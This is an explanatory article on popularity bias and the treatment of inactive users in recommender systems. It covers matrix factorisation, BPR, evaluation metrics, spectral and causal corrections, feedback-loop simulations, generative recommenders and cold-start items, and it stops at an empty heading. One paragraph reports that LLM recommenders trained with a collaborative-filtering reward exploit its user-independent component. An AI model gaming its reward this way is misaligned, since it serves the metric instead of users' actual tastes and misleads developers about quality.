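# Popularity bias and the treatment of active and inactive users in recommender systems

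## How recommender systems learn from records of use

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items, such as films, songs, products or jobs, for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Most such systems learn from records of what people have clicked, watched, bought or rated. A few popular items account for most of these interactions, which *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats as a basic difficulty for recommenders in real use. Similarly, a small group of users is very active, while most leave only a few records.

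Systems trained on records of use tend to recommend popular items more often than users' own histories warrant, a tendency called popularity bias. They also tend to give less accurate recommendations to inactive users, who have short histories, than to active ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, describe this gap as the user-side counterpart of popularity bias. In one of their groupings, the 5% of users with the most interactions count as active and everyone else as inactive. Both effects result from the usual way of building a recommender.

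### The interaction matrix

Suppose a small film service has four users and five films. In the invented table below, a 1 means the user has watched the film.

| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 | Films watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | | | | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | | | | 1 | 2 |
| Dan | | | 1 | | | 1 |
| Viewers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

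A table of users by items like this one is called an interaction matrix. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) calls the entries in such a matrix implicit feedback, because the service logs them automatically and users don't have to state an opinion. The matrix contains only positive observations. Ben's empty cell under Film 5 may mean that he dislikes the film or that he has never come across it, and the matrix doesn't show which.

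Real matrices are far emptier. Li and colleagues used one built from Amazon reviews of beauty products, with 22,363 users, 12,101 items and 198,502 recorded interactions, which fill about 7 in every 10,000 cells.

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's preferences from the recorded behaviour of many users. Suppose Ben has watched Films 1 and 2, Ann has watched Films 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Cara has watched Films 1 and 5. Ben has more films in common with Ann than with Cara, so on this evidence he is more likely to enjoy Film 3 or Film 4 than Film 5. This prediction needs no description of the films. *Collaborative filtering*, a page in Google's course for developers, contrasts this method with content-based filtering, which matches films to a user by their features and ignores what other people did.

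### A vector for every user and every item

Matrix factorisation is a standard way to do the same reasoning with numbers. The model gives each user a short vector (a list of numbers) and each item another vector of the same length. The score for a user and an item is the inner product of the two: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. In the notation of Rendle and colleagues, with $w_u$ for the user's vector and $h_i$ for the item's,

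$$\hat{x}_{ui} = \sum_{f} w_{uf}\, h_{if}$$

If Ben's vector is (0.9, 0.3), Film 3's is (0.6, −0.2) and Film 5's is (0.1, 0.8), then Film 3 scores 0.54 − 0.06 = 0.48 for Ben and Film 5 scores 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, so Film 3 ranks higher. The example on Google's page uses hand-made entries, such as whether a film is for children or adults. In practice the system learns the entries during training, and they need not correspond to anything a person would name. Li and colleagues used vectors of 64 entries.

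Matrix factorisation is old but still widely used. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) surveyed 50 papers from the reproducibility track of the field's main conference between 2020 and 2025. Only six algorithms appeared ten or more times, including matrix factorisation, its BPR variant (explained below) and MostPop, which recommends the most popular items to everybody. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024) found that a carefully tuned BPR model beat Mult-VAE, a neural-network recommender, by 10% on a large dataset of songs. It also found that some open-source versions of BPR departed from the original design and lost up to half of its performance, so a weak result for BPR in a comparison may reflect a weak implementation.

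### Training on observed choices

The vectors start out as arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them until the scores fit the matrix. The difficulty is how to treat the empty cells. Google's *Matrix factorization* points out that if training ignores them and requires only that every recorded interaction score close to 1, a model that outputs 1 for everything fits perfectly but recommends nothing useful. Rendle and colleagues object to filling the empty cells with zeros, because a model flexible enough to fit the data would then score them all zero, and these are the cells it will later have to rank.

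Their solution, Bayesian Personalized Ranking or BPR, trains on pairs. It assumes that a user prefers an item she has chosen to one she has not, and it asks only that the scores come out in that order. Each training example is a triple: a user *u*, an item *i* that the user chose, and an item *j* that the user did not choose. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

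Θ stands for all the vectors, and the term with λ keeps their entries small so that the model does not fit noise in the data. In Ben's case, the score is 0.84 for Film 2, which he watched, and 0.33 for Film 5, which he did not. The difference is 0.51, and σ(0.51) is 0.62, so the triple adds 0.47 to the loss. If the two scores were swapped, it would add 0.98.

For each triple, the training algorithm moves Ben's vector and Film 2's closer together, and Ben's and Film 5's further apart. The changes are larger when the model ranks the two films in the wrong order. The beauty matrix alone yields about 2.4 billion triples, too many to work through in full, so Rendle and colleagues draw triples at random. Li and colleagues, who trained all their models with the BPR loss, pair each recorded interaction with one randomly chosen unseen item in every pass over the data.

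### From scores to a list of ten

After training, the simplest system scores every item the user has not yet chosen and shows the top-ranked ones. Large services split this work into stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* uses YouTube as an example. Candidate generation cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, a more precise model scores those and selects about ten, and a final re-ranking step adjusts the order for freshness, diversity or fairness.

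Research on re-ranking mostly uses a shorter version of this pipeline. A base model, which can be any recommender that outputs scores, produces a list of N candidate items for each user. The re-ranking step then selects and orders K of them. Li and colleagues evaluate the first ten items. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, notes that when a later stage decides the order, the earlier stage should mainly aim to include the relevant items, wherever they fall in the list.

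To test the lists, researchers hide part of the matrix before training and check how many of the hidden items are recommended. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of the interactions, used 10% to choose the best version of each model and kept 10% for the final test. The hidden items that a user chose are that user's relevance labels.

F1@10 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of the ten recommended items that are relevant, and recall is the share of the user's relevant items that appear among the ten. If a user has three hidden relevant items and the list contains two of them, precision is 2/10, recall is 2/3, and F1@10 is 0.31.

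The order of the list affects NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) but not F1. NDCG@10 gives a relevant item at position *r* a credit of 1/log₂(*r* + 1), then divides the sum of the credits by the highest sum possible for that user. In the example, the two hits earn 0.63 and 0.39, a total of 1.02. A perfect list would have the three hidden items in the first three places, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so NDCG@10 is 1.02/2.13 = 0.48. If the two hits were in ninth and tenth place instead, it would be 0.28.

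The maximum F1@10 depends on how many items are hidden for each user, which matters when comparing groups of users. A user with one hidden item cannot score above 2/11, or about 0.18, even with a perfect list, whereas a user with ten hidden items can score 1. NDCG@10 can reach 1 for both.

Published scores may not be comparable even when they have the same name. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, fed identical recommendations and test data to ten software libraries. All ten gave the same precision and recall. For NDCG, seven returned 0.093, two returned slightly lower values because they used other formulas, and one returned 0.463 because a bug left out the division by the best possible total.

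Which items the hidden ones are ranked against makes a bigger difference to the scores. Scoring the whole catalogue for every test case takes a lot of computation. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a dataset on which a single test requires 887,369 ranked lists of 172,756 items each. Many researchers therefore rank the hidden items against a small random sample. Li and colleagues used 100 unseen items per user. With a sample of that size, the formula in *Widespread Flaws* implies that a hidden item that a model ranks 500th among 12,101 would still land in the top ten about 99 times in 100. Li and colleagues report an NDCG@10 of 0.43 for a matrix factorisation model on the beauty data, but this was measured against only about 100 items per user, and the same model would score much lower against the full catalogue. Sampling can also change the order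 in which models rank. The survey *Negative Sampling in Recommendation* (2024) cites several proofs that sampled scores are inconsistent with full ones.

### Two skews in one table

The bottom row of the film table gives each film's popularity, from three viewers down to one, and these totals are the starting point for studying popularity bias. The last column gives each user's activity, from four films down to one, which is used to study how recommender systems treat inactive users.

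Dan's case involves both. He has watched only Film 3, and the only other person who has watched it is Ann, so any recommendation for Dan rests on her record. Of the three other films she has watched, Film 1 has the most viewers. During training, triples from three users have pulled its vector towards their own. Google's *Candidate generation overview* warns that inner-product scores favour items that occur often, because the score depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. The system will probably recommend Film 1 to Dan. He may like it, since popular items are often popular for good reason, and a skewed matrix is not by itself a fault in the system. But there is little evidence that Dan in particular would like it, and his own vector was trained on only one recorded choice.

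Testing may not expose popularity bias. Zhu and colleagues point out that randomly splitting the interactions gives the test data the same skew as the training data, so a model gets credit for favouring popular items. They instead build test sets in which every item is equally common.

### Where a correction can go

Developers can correct for a skew toward popular items or active users in the data, the training or the finished list of recommendations. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) groups the literature on popularity bias into these three categories, called pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

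Changing the data means editing the matrix before learning starts. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the most popular items from the catalogue and studied how this changed users' experience of the recommendations. Others sample a smaller, more balanced set of records, but the sample may no longer represent the users.

Changing the training usually means changing the loss. Rendle mentions weights that reduce the influence of popular items, or of heavy users so that their behaviour does not dominate everyone's experience. Zhu and colleagues use inverse propensity scoring, which divides each recorded interaction by the estimated probability that an item the user would like appears in the record. If that probability is one in two for a famous film and one in twenty for an obscure one, a recorded viewing of the obscure film counts ten times as much.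 Because nobody can observe these probabilities, most methods estimate them from item popularity, and errors in the estimates carry over into the loss.

Most researchers who try to reduce bias change how the model is trained. Of the 24 studies in the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), 17 took this approach, three changed the finished list of recommendations, two changed the data, and two changed the system's architecture.

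Li and colleagues stress that re-ranking the finished list makes no assumptions about the base model, so a service can add it to its existing recommender without retraining. However, re-ranking can only choose among the base model's top N candidates, so it cannot recover an item that an inactive user would have wanted if the base model placed it below the Nth position.

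## How training and retraining amplify item popularity

Re-ranking starts from the base model's candidates, which are usually much more skewed towards popular items than the training data. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, using data on 47,890 users and 26,047 films from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of films received 86.3% of the interactions but filled more than 99.7% of the places in a matrix factorisation model's recommendation lists. The top 0.6%, about 156 films, filled more than 63% of the places.

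Researchers call it bias amplification when recommendations are more skewed toward popular items than the training data. Some of it arises within a single training run. More can follow when the service logs how users respond to its recommendations and trains the next model on those responses.

### A pattern common to all users

Lin and colleagues look for the cause in the score matrix, the table of scores that a trained model gives to every pairing of user and item. A standard operation called singular value decomposition rewrites any such table $\hat{Y}$ as a sum of simpler ones:

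$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, p_k\, q_k^{\top}$$

Each term is one pattern. The vector $p_k$ has a number for every user, and $q_k$ has a number for every item. The pattern's entry for a user and an item is the product of their two numbers and the singular value $\sigma_k$, which sets the pattern's size. All the *p* and *q* vectors have length 1 and the terms are in order of decreasing $\sigma_k$, so the first term is the closest approximation of the whole table that a single pattern can give.

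If a model perfectly reproduced the previous section's table of four users and five films, its score matrix would be the table itself. The first pattern in that matrix has a singular value of 2.42, and its numbers for Films 1 to 5 are 0.67, 0.53, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.14. The films' viewer counts (3, 2, 2, 1 and 1), rescaled to length 1, are 0.69, 0.46, 0.46, 0.23 and 0.23. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.99, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. On this pattern alone, Film 1 ranks first for every user, because a user's number scales all the film scores equally and doesn't change their order. The differences between users, including Cara's viewing of Film 5, appear only in the smaller patterns.

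The same holds for larger models. Lin and colleagues trained matrix factorisation and two graph neural networks, LightGCN and XSimGCL, on film ratings from MovieLens and Douban and on clicks from the news site Globo. They trained each model with three loss functions, including BPR. The cosine similarity between $q_1$ and the vector *r* of item popularity was above 0.98 in every case. Since the *q* vectors are at right angles to one another, the later patterns contain almost no information about popularity.

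They also prove a lower bound on this similarity. It assumes that popularity follows a power law, in which the *g*-th most popular item has interactions in proportion to $g^{-\alpha}$, so that a larger α means a steeper skew. For a model with enough capacity to fit the data,

$$\cos(r, q_1) \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{\rho\,(\rho+1-\zeta(\alpha))}{\zeta(2\alpha)}}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{r_{\max}}$$

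where $r_{\max}$ is the number of interactions of the most popular item and ζ(α) is the endless sum $1 + 2^{-\alpha} + 3^{-\alpha} + \dots$ If α is above 2, a simpler bound holds, $\sqrt{(2-\zeta(\alpha))/\zeta(2\alpha)}$, which is 0.89 at α = 3 and approaches 1 as α grows. The proof uses the fact that *r* is the sum of the matrix's rows. An interaction matrix has no negative entries, so the first pattern needs none either, and the users' contributions to it add up instead of cancelling out.

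Real data are much less skewed than the theorem requires. With α above 2, the most popular item would have more than 60% of all interactions. The MovieLens data that Lin and colleagues used contain 995,154 ratings of 3,043 films, and they put the top film's count at about 4,600, which is less than 0.5%. The longer bound doesn't cover this case either, because ζ(α) is finite only when α exceeds 1, and the top film would then still have more than a tenth of the ratings. The evidence for actual datasets therefore comes from the measured similarities, while the theorem explains why the match should become closer as the skew increases.

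### Why the first pattern gains on the others

Popularity is amplified when the smaller patterns, which carry individual taste, shrink or vanish while the first pattern, which stores popularity, remains. If every pattern kept its proper size, the scores would reproduce the data without amplifying popularity.

One cause is the length of the vectors. A model with *d* entries per vector can hold at most *d* patterns in its scores before the activation function, a final rescaling that some models apply. In the film table, the first pattern accounts for 65% of the total when size is measured by the squared singular value. A model with two-entry vectors would keep only the two largest patterns, and the first would make up 76% of what remained. A model with one-entry vectors would keep only the first. Lin and colleagues trained models with progressively shorter vectors on MovieLens and found that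 the first pattern's share of the total and popular items' share of the lists both rose.

The other cause is the order in which training learns the patterns. For matrix factorisation under gradient descent with very small steps, Lin and colleagues take over an earlier result for how the *k*-th singular value grows with training time *t*:

$$\sigma_k(t) = \frac{s_k\, e^{2 s_k t}}{e^{2 s_k t} - 1 + s_k/\sigma_k(0)}$$

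Here $s_k$ is its final value. Suppose two patterns both start at 0.01, with final values of 10 and 1. At *t* = 0.5, the larger has reached 9.57 and the smaller only 0.027, a ratio of about 360 to 1 that will eventually settle at 10 to 1. Stopping early therefore gives a model in which popularity counts for far more than it should. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, popularity bias was worst at the start of training and then declined, but many of the smaller singular values were still far from their final values at the end. Training much longer would reduce the bias further, but it would require more computation and risk fitting noise.

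A second theorem connects the singular values to the lists. Let η be the share of users whose top recommendation is the single most popular item. Given the power law and a near-perfect match between $q_1$ and popularity,

$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac{\phi(a)}{n}, \qquad a=\frac{\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\dots}{\sigma_1\,(1-2^{-\alpha})}\,\sqrt{2\,\zeta(2\alpha)}$$

where *n* is the number of users and φ(*a*) counts the users whose number in $p_1$ is greater than *a*. The most popular item is certain to win for a user if its lead in the first pattern exceeds anything the other patterns could add to a rival's score. As $\sigma_1$ comes to dominate the other singular values, the threshold *a* falls, more users pass it, and the bound rises.

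This bound, too, describes an extreme. Because $p_1$ has length 1, a typical entry for the 6,022 MovieLens users is about 0.013, so the bound is informative for a typical user only if the other singular values sum to less than 1% of $\sigma_1$. The bound shows the direction of the effect, but the experiments with vector length and training time are better evidence of its size.

### Penalising the largest singular value

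If the first pattern is too large, an obvious remedy is to shrink it. Lin and colleagues' method, ReSN, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss *L*:

$$L_{\text{ReSN}} = L + \beta\, \lVert \hat{Y} \rVert_2^2$$

The term $\lVert \hat{Y} \rVert_2$ is the spectral norm, which equals $\sigma_1$, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the norm directly takes a great deal of computation. The Douban score matrix has 1.25 billion entries, and the usual algorithms pass over it repeatedly at every training step.

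The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the length of the vector $\hat{Y}q_1$. Because $q_1$ is almost the same as *r* rescaled to length 1, multiplying the score matrix by the rescaled popularity vector gives a vector whose length approximates $\sigma_1$, without any search. To avoid building the score matrix, Lin and colleagues apply the penalty to $UV^{\top}$, the product of the user vectors and the item vectors before the activation function, and estimate $q_1$ from the column sums of this product, rescaled to length 1. These calculations only require multiplying narrow matrices by single vectors, so the work grows with the number of users plus the number of items, rather than with their product.

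On Douban, the estimate of the squared norm was within 0.5% of the true value. One pass over the data took 2.12 seconds with ReSN, 2.10 seconds with plain matrix factorisation, and more than 16 hours with the direct calculation.

As β increased, the popular items' share of the lists fell steadily, while accuracy first rose and then declined. Lin and colleagues conclude that popularity is partly a sign of quality, and that a correction should remove only its excess influence.

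### Popularity as a hidden common cause

The spectral account takes the interaction matrix as given, while a rival account explains how popularity gets into it. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents a causal graph in which an item's popularity *Z* has two effects. It affects the choice *C* directly, because popular items are more attractive to users who follow the crowd. It also affects which item *I* a user *U* sees, because the recommender shows popular items more often. Popularity is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, and it makes popular items look like better matches than they are.

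Ordinary training estimates the first of these two quantities, and Zhang and colleagues want the second:

$$P(C\mid U,I)=\sum_z P(C\mid U,I,z)\,P(z\mid I), \qquad P(C\mid do(U,I))=\sum_z P(C\mid U,I,z)\,P(z)$$

The *do* stands for an intervention, so the left side is the probability that the user would choose the item if the service had decided what to show without regard to popularity. A service could measure this by showing items at random, but that would annoy its users, and outside researchers can't run such an experiment. The formula on the right gives the same quantity from ordinary logs if the graph is correct.

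The method, PD, trains a score that multiplies two factors. One measures the match between the user's and the item's vectors, and the other is $m^{\gamma}$, where *m* is the item's share of all interactions in that period and γ is a small constant. With γ = 0.1, an item with 100 times as many interactions as another gets a score 1.58 times as high for the same match. Because the popularity factor explains part of the popular item's clicks, training doesn't have to raise the match factor to account for them. When recommending, PD drops the popularity factor and ranks by match alone. A variant, PDA, also uses a forecast of each item's popularity in the coming period.

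Zhang and colleagues tested this on Douban and on short-video data from Kwai and Tencent. They divided each dataset into ten periods and tested on the last. To check for amplification, they sorted the items by popularity into ten groups with equal numbers of training interactions. A recommender that only reproduced the data would give each group 10% of the recommendations. With BPR matrix factorisation, the groups' shares fell almost linearly from the most popular to the least popular, and PD made the shares much more even.

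PD also raised recall in the top 20, the share of users' later choices that appeared among the 20 recommended items, from 0.0274 to 0.0453 on Douban and from 0.0054 to 0.0143 on Kwai. PDA raised it further, to 0.056 and 0.028. So some popularity is useful for prediction, although part of the gain may be circular, since users in the test period could mostly click only on what the platform's own recommender showed them.

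Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, use a different graph. It has no arrow from popularity to exposure. Instead, the item affects the score by two paths, one through its match with the user and one directly, and they treat the direct path as the bias. Their method, MACR, trains the score as $\hat{y}_k\,\sigma(\hat{y}_i)\,\sigma(\hat{y}_u)$, in which $\hat{y}_k$ is the match and the other two factors, each between 0 and 1, depend only on the item and only on the user. For the final ranking it subtracts the score that the pair would have had with a fixed reference match *c*:

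$$(\hat{y}_k - c)\;\sigma(\hat{y}_i)\;\sigma(\hat{y}_u)$$

Suppose a popular phone has a match of 2 and an item factor of 0.9, and a basketball has a match of 3 and an item factor of 0.5. Leaving aside the user factor, which is the same for both, the phone scores 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the basketball 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the phone ranks higher. Subtracting *c* = 1.5 from each match before multiplying lowers the phone's score to 0.45 and the basketball's to 0.75, so the basketball ranks higher.

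Three researchers worked on both papers, but the papers use different causal graphs. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts causal methods into three families by the structure they assume, then proposes a new graph with eight variables. Ordinary log data cannot easily show which graph is right. Lin and colleagues object to the whole causal approach, arguing that researchers postulate the graph, that unmeasured factors may invalidate it, and that an arrow from popularity to score does not explain how a model comes to store popularity.

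The second half of that objection is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who do mention a mechanism, which is that training gives popular items longer vectors. The two accounts also address different questions. Lin and colleagues explain how a model exaggerates the skew it receives, but they cannot determine from a matrix alone how much of that skew comes from taste and how much from earlier exposure. Separating the two requires either an assumption about causes or data from randomised exposure.

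Lin and colleagues compared all three methods on the same matrix factorisation model. The table gives each method's NDCG@20, the NDCG score for its top 20 recommendations. The "random" test set contains randomly held-out interactions, and in the "even" test set all items are equally common.

| Method | MovieLens, random | MovieLens, even | Douban, random | Douban, even | Globo, random | Globo, even |
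|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.3572 | 0.1490 | 0.0440 | 0.0116 | 0.1709 | 0.0028 |
| MACR | 0.3732 | 0.1647 | 0.0441 | 0.0145 | 0.1782 | 0.0253 |
| PDA | 0.3688 | 0.1662 | 0.0446 | 0.0171 | 0.1725 | 0.0243 |
| ReSN | 0.3857 | 0.1745 | 0.0456 | 0.0186 | 0.1682 | 0.0256 |

All three corrections help a lot on the even tests but little on most of the random ones. ReSN usually leads, but on Globo's random test it does worse than no correction. On two other datasets, whose test ratings came from items shown at random, ReSN outperformed every other method tested. These are the cleanest tests of taste, but they are small. One of them, Coat, has 290 users.

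Whether a method looks good can depend on how it is tested. DICE, an earlier causal method, had done well on test sets with evened-out popularity. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on data split by time, which keeps the real popularity skew, it was about as accurate as uncorrected BPR.

Users also differ in how strongly they prefer popular items. On Douban, Tan and colleagues counted 32,823 users who made at least half their clicks on the most popular 10% of films and 14,975 whose share was lower. Correcting for popularity equally across all users takes popular films away from the first group, who seem to like them.

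### When recommendations become training data

In a running service, the recommended lists influence what people click, and those clicks enter the interaction matrix used to train the next model. An item that nobody sees collects no clicks. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* points out that the loop also affects evaluation, because responses to recommended items end up in the test data.

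Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, had no live platform to test this on, so they simulated one. They began with the MovieLens-1M dataset, in which 6,040 users gave 1,000,209 ratings to 3,706 films, and repeated the same cycle 20 times:

1. Train a recommender on 80% of the current ratings.
2. Give every user a list.
3. Have each user pick from the list at random, with the probability falling exponentially from the top of the list downwards.
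4. Invent a rating for the pick and add it to the user's record, unless the film is already there.

They ran this with BPR, UserKNN (which predicts from the ratings of similar users), and a most-popular list that leaves out films the user has already seen.

They also derive how fast the skew should grow. If the data hold |D| interactions, users add K more in a round, and the recommended items are more popular than the average record by θ, then the average popularity in the data rises by

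$$\frac{K\,\theta}{|D|+K}$$

If each user adds one film, K is 6,040 and the average moves by 0.6% of θ in the first round. After 20 rounds, accepted recommendations would make up at most about 11% of the data. The derivation assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it shows that a bias accumulates if it lasts, and the simulation has to show whether it lasts.

In the simulation, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the 20 rounds for all three algorithms, most steeply for BPR. The share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's list fell, again most clearly for BPR, which had started with relatively wide coverage. Mansoury and colleagues plot these results without giving the numbers and leave the reason for BPR's steeper rise to later work.

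The researchers compared users by gender. Women made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. The researchers described each group's taste by the genres of the films in its records and measured how far this moved from round to round. Men's and women's records grew much more alike, mainly because the women's moved towards the starting average of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated. The men's records moved slightly away from that average. Women's records also moved further from their own starting point than men's did. These changes were in the system's picture of the users, whose actual tastes played no part in the simulation.

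Mansoury and colleagues attribute the difference between women and men to women's minority status, but women's shorter records could explain some of it. Women had 144 ratings on average and men had 174, so adding the same number of films changes a woman's record more. The effect would be much stronger for inactive users. If someone with 20 ratings accepted one recommendation per round, recommendations would make up half of their record after 20 rounds. Mansoury and colleagues suggest grouping users by how many ratings they have as a next step.

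The simulation's formula for inventing ratings is a weak point. It adds the user's average rating to the product of the user's standard deviation and the film's average. For a user who averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1 and a film that averages 3.9, that comes to 7.5, which the simulation cuts to the maximum of 5. As printed, the formula would give almost everything five stars. This matters only for UserKNN, since the other two algorithms don't use the rating values.

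Later simulations consistently show the feedback loop favouring popular items, but they differ on whether each person's consumption becomes less varied. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reports that in several simulations the loop made popular items more popular and unpopular items less popular. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on new purchases. With most recommenders, overall purchases became more concentrated on a few products, while each customer bought a wider range. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), however, the variety of what each individual consumed shrank over time with every recommender and dataset when simulated users accepted recommendations at a fixed rate. The result for individuals seems to depend on what a model assumes about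 how often people follow recommendations.

Mansoury and colleagues' simulated users also never search for a film, hear of one from a friend or see a new release. *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that search, browsing and front pages all feed the record, each with its own bias. These routes could weaken or strengthen the loop. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2021) adds that real customers may stop trusting a recommender after several bad experiences, and some may leave the service. The simulated users keep choosing from the list for all 20 rounds.

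Evidence from running services is thinner and mostly indirect. The Austrian newspaper DiePresse replaced a list of its most popular articles with personalised recommendations based on the articles' content. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) covers two weeks of this change in late 2020, with more than a million anonymous sessions and over 15,000 subscribers. Popularity bias decreased for the anonymous readers. However, a most-popular list is the most biased possible starting point, and a content-based system doesn't learn from other readers' clicks, so the study provides little evidence about collaborative filtering.

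Other services have tried to break the loop through exploration, deliberately showing users some items outside their recorded interests. In an A/B test on a large platform, *PIE* (2023) found that exploration spread impressions more evenly over interests and increased the number of strong connections between users and content creators by 3.5%. The increase was only 0.55% when users' responses to the unfamiliar content were not fed back into the model, which suggests that much of the benefit came from retraining on less biased data.

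Ordinary A/B tests may miss such effects altogether. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) explains that both groups in a test draw on the same pool of content, so an item discovered through exploration in one group becomes available to the other. The researchers therefore split the content as well as the users, and found that exploration enlarged the pool. None of these studies tracked the skew of a live collaborative filter through successive rounds of retraining, which is the process the simulations are meant to describe.

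### Generative recommenders

Many recent recommenders no longer compute an inner product for every item. A generative recommender, often built on a large language model, gives each item a short code of several tokens, ordered from broad category to fine detail, and generates the next item's code one token at a time. These models have no score matrix of the kind Lin and colleagues analysed, but they still show popularity bias.

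Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three leading generative recommenders in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*. The most popular 20% of items filled more than 97% of the places in the recommendation lists. LC-Rec, one of the three, had a hit rate up to 45 times higher for these items than for the rest. Enlarging its language model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not reduce the bias.

Their explanation is based on the training loss, which raises the probability of the correct token and lowers that of all others. Tokens that belong mainly to rare items are hardly ever correct, so training almost always pushes them down. The disadvantage multiplies along the code. If the model overrates the popular token by a factor of at least γ at each step where a rare item competes with a popular one, then after *z* such steps the rare item's probability is too low by a factor of at least $\gamma^z$.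 With γ = 1.5 and three steps, this factor is about 3.4.

The derivation leaves out the upward push a rare token gets on the few occasions when it is correct. In a model flexible enough to match the data, this would balance the downward push, and the token would keep its true share. The argument applies to models that do not fit the data perfectly, such as Lin and colleagues' model.

Yin and colleagues' remedy, Ghost, gives rare items codes that branch off from those of similar popular items at one fixed step, and penalizes the model for predicting popular tokens when a rare item is correct. It reduced the bias considerably but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

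In *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) check for amplification more directly by comparing the model's token probabilities with how often the tokens occur in the test data. They report that the model amplified the most popular group of tokens by 246% on average. Amplification was worse at the second token than at the first, and recall in the top five fell from 0.123 to 0.100. They attribute this to the model using the same encoding of the user's history and the same amount of computation for every token. Their alternative adds computation before every token and gives the later steps more detail from the user's history. It improved accuracy and diversity on four datasets.

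A language model can also amplify popularity through its training reward. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) finds that language models trained with a reward based on collaborative filtering exploit the part that is the same for every user, which is an item's average score across all histories. This average is related to popularity but not identical to it. Like the first pattern in a score matrix, it favours certain items for everyone.

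The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models without recommendation training often have a weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders. The bias also depends on how a service uses the model. In *EchoTrace* (2026), two systems that used language models to write extra training data increased popularity bias on all three datasets. A third, which had the language model recommend items directly, left the bias unchanged or reduced it slightly, but between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were unreliable or were for items that did not exist. These invented items may account for some of the apparent diversity.

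### New items

*On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) shows that popularity bias affects even new items, which have no interactions. Collaborative filtering has no vector for such an item, so one solution is to train a second model to predict, from the item's text or images, the vector that the collaborative filter would probably have learned. The second model also learns the first one's bias. It predicts high popularity for new items that resemble existing hits, and the prediction is often wrong.

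The model GoRec was tested on an Amazon electronics dataset with 12,601 new items. The 50 new items it recommended most filled 27.6% of all places in users' top-20 lists, while 1,326 appeared in no list. The favoured items were often similar in content to products in the top 1% by popularity. Some filled tens of thousands of places even though only a handful of users in the test data wanted them.

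The bias again shows in the length of the vectors, as the model recommended items with longer vectors more often. Meehan and Pauwels therefore move every vector's length towards the average after training, by an amount the service can set. A setting of 1 halves each vector's distance from the average length. For GoRec on the electronics data, a score for how evenly recommendations were spread across items rose from 0.15 to 0.33, while NDCG@20 fell from 0.0175 to 0.0166. On a dataset of short videos, the evenness score rose from 0.32 to 0.49 and accuracy improved slightly.

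The simplest baseline recommends new items whose content is similar to what the user has already chosen, without learning anything about popularity. In top-20 lists, it had a higher NDCG than GoRec and the two other generative models on all three datasets, and it spread its recommendations more evenly than any of them did before the correction. In top-50 lists, GoRec was more accurate on the electronics and video data, but the baseline's recommendations were still more even.

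## How active users shape what the model learns

Many users have only a few interactions. In the beauty data that Li and colleagues used, about 30% of users had fewer than five interactions in the training set, 15.40% had ten or more, and 1.44% had thirty or more. Activity was slightly less skewed in the grocery data, where 21.22% of users had ten or more interactions and 2.75% had thirty or more.

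Papers often don't distinguish between two reasons why users with short records get worse recommendations. Li and colleagues write that inactive users supply too little training data and that more active users may dominate the model. Fu, Xian and colleagues (2020) make both claims in a single sentence of *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs*.

Scarcity means the interaction matrix doesn't hold enough information about an inactive user, and changing the weights in the loss can't add any. Dominance means the information is there, but training fits the active users at the inactive users' expense.

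### Scarcity

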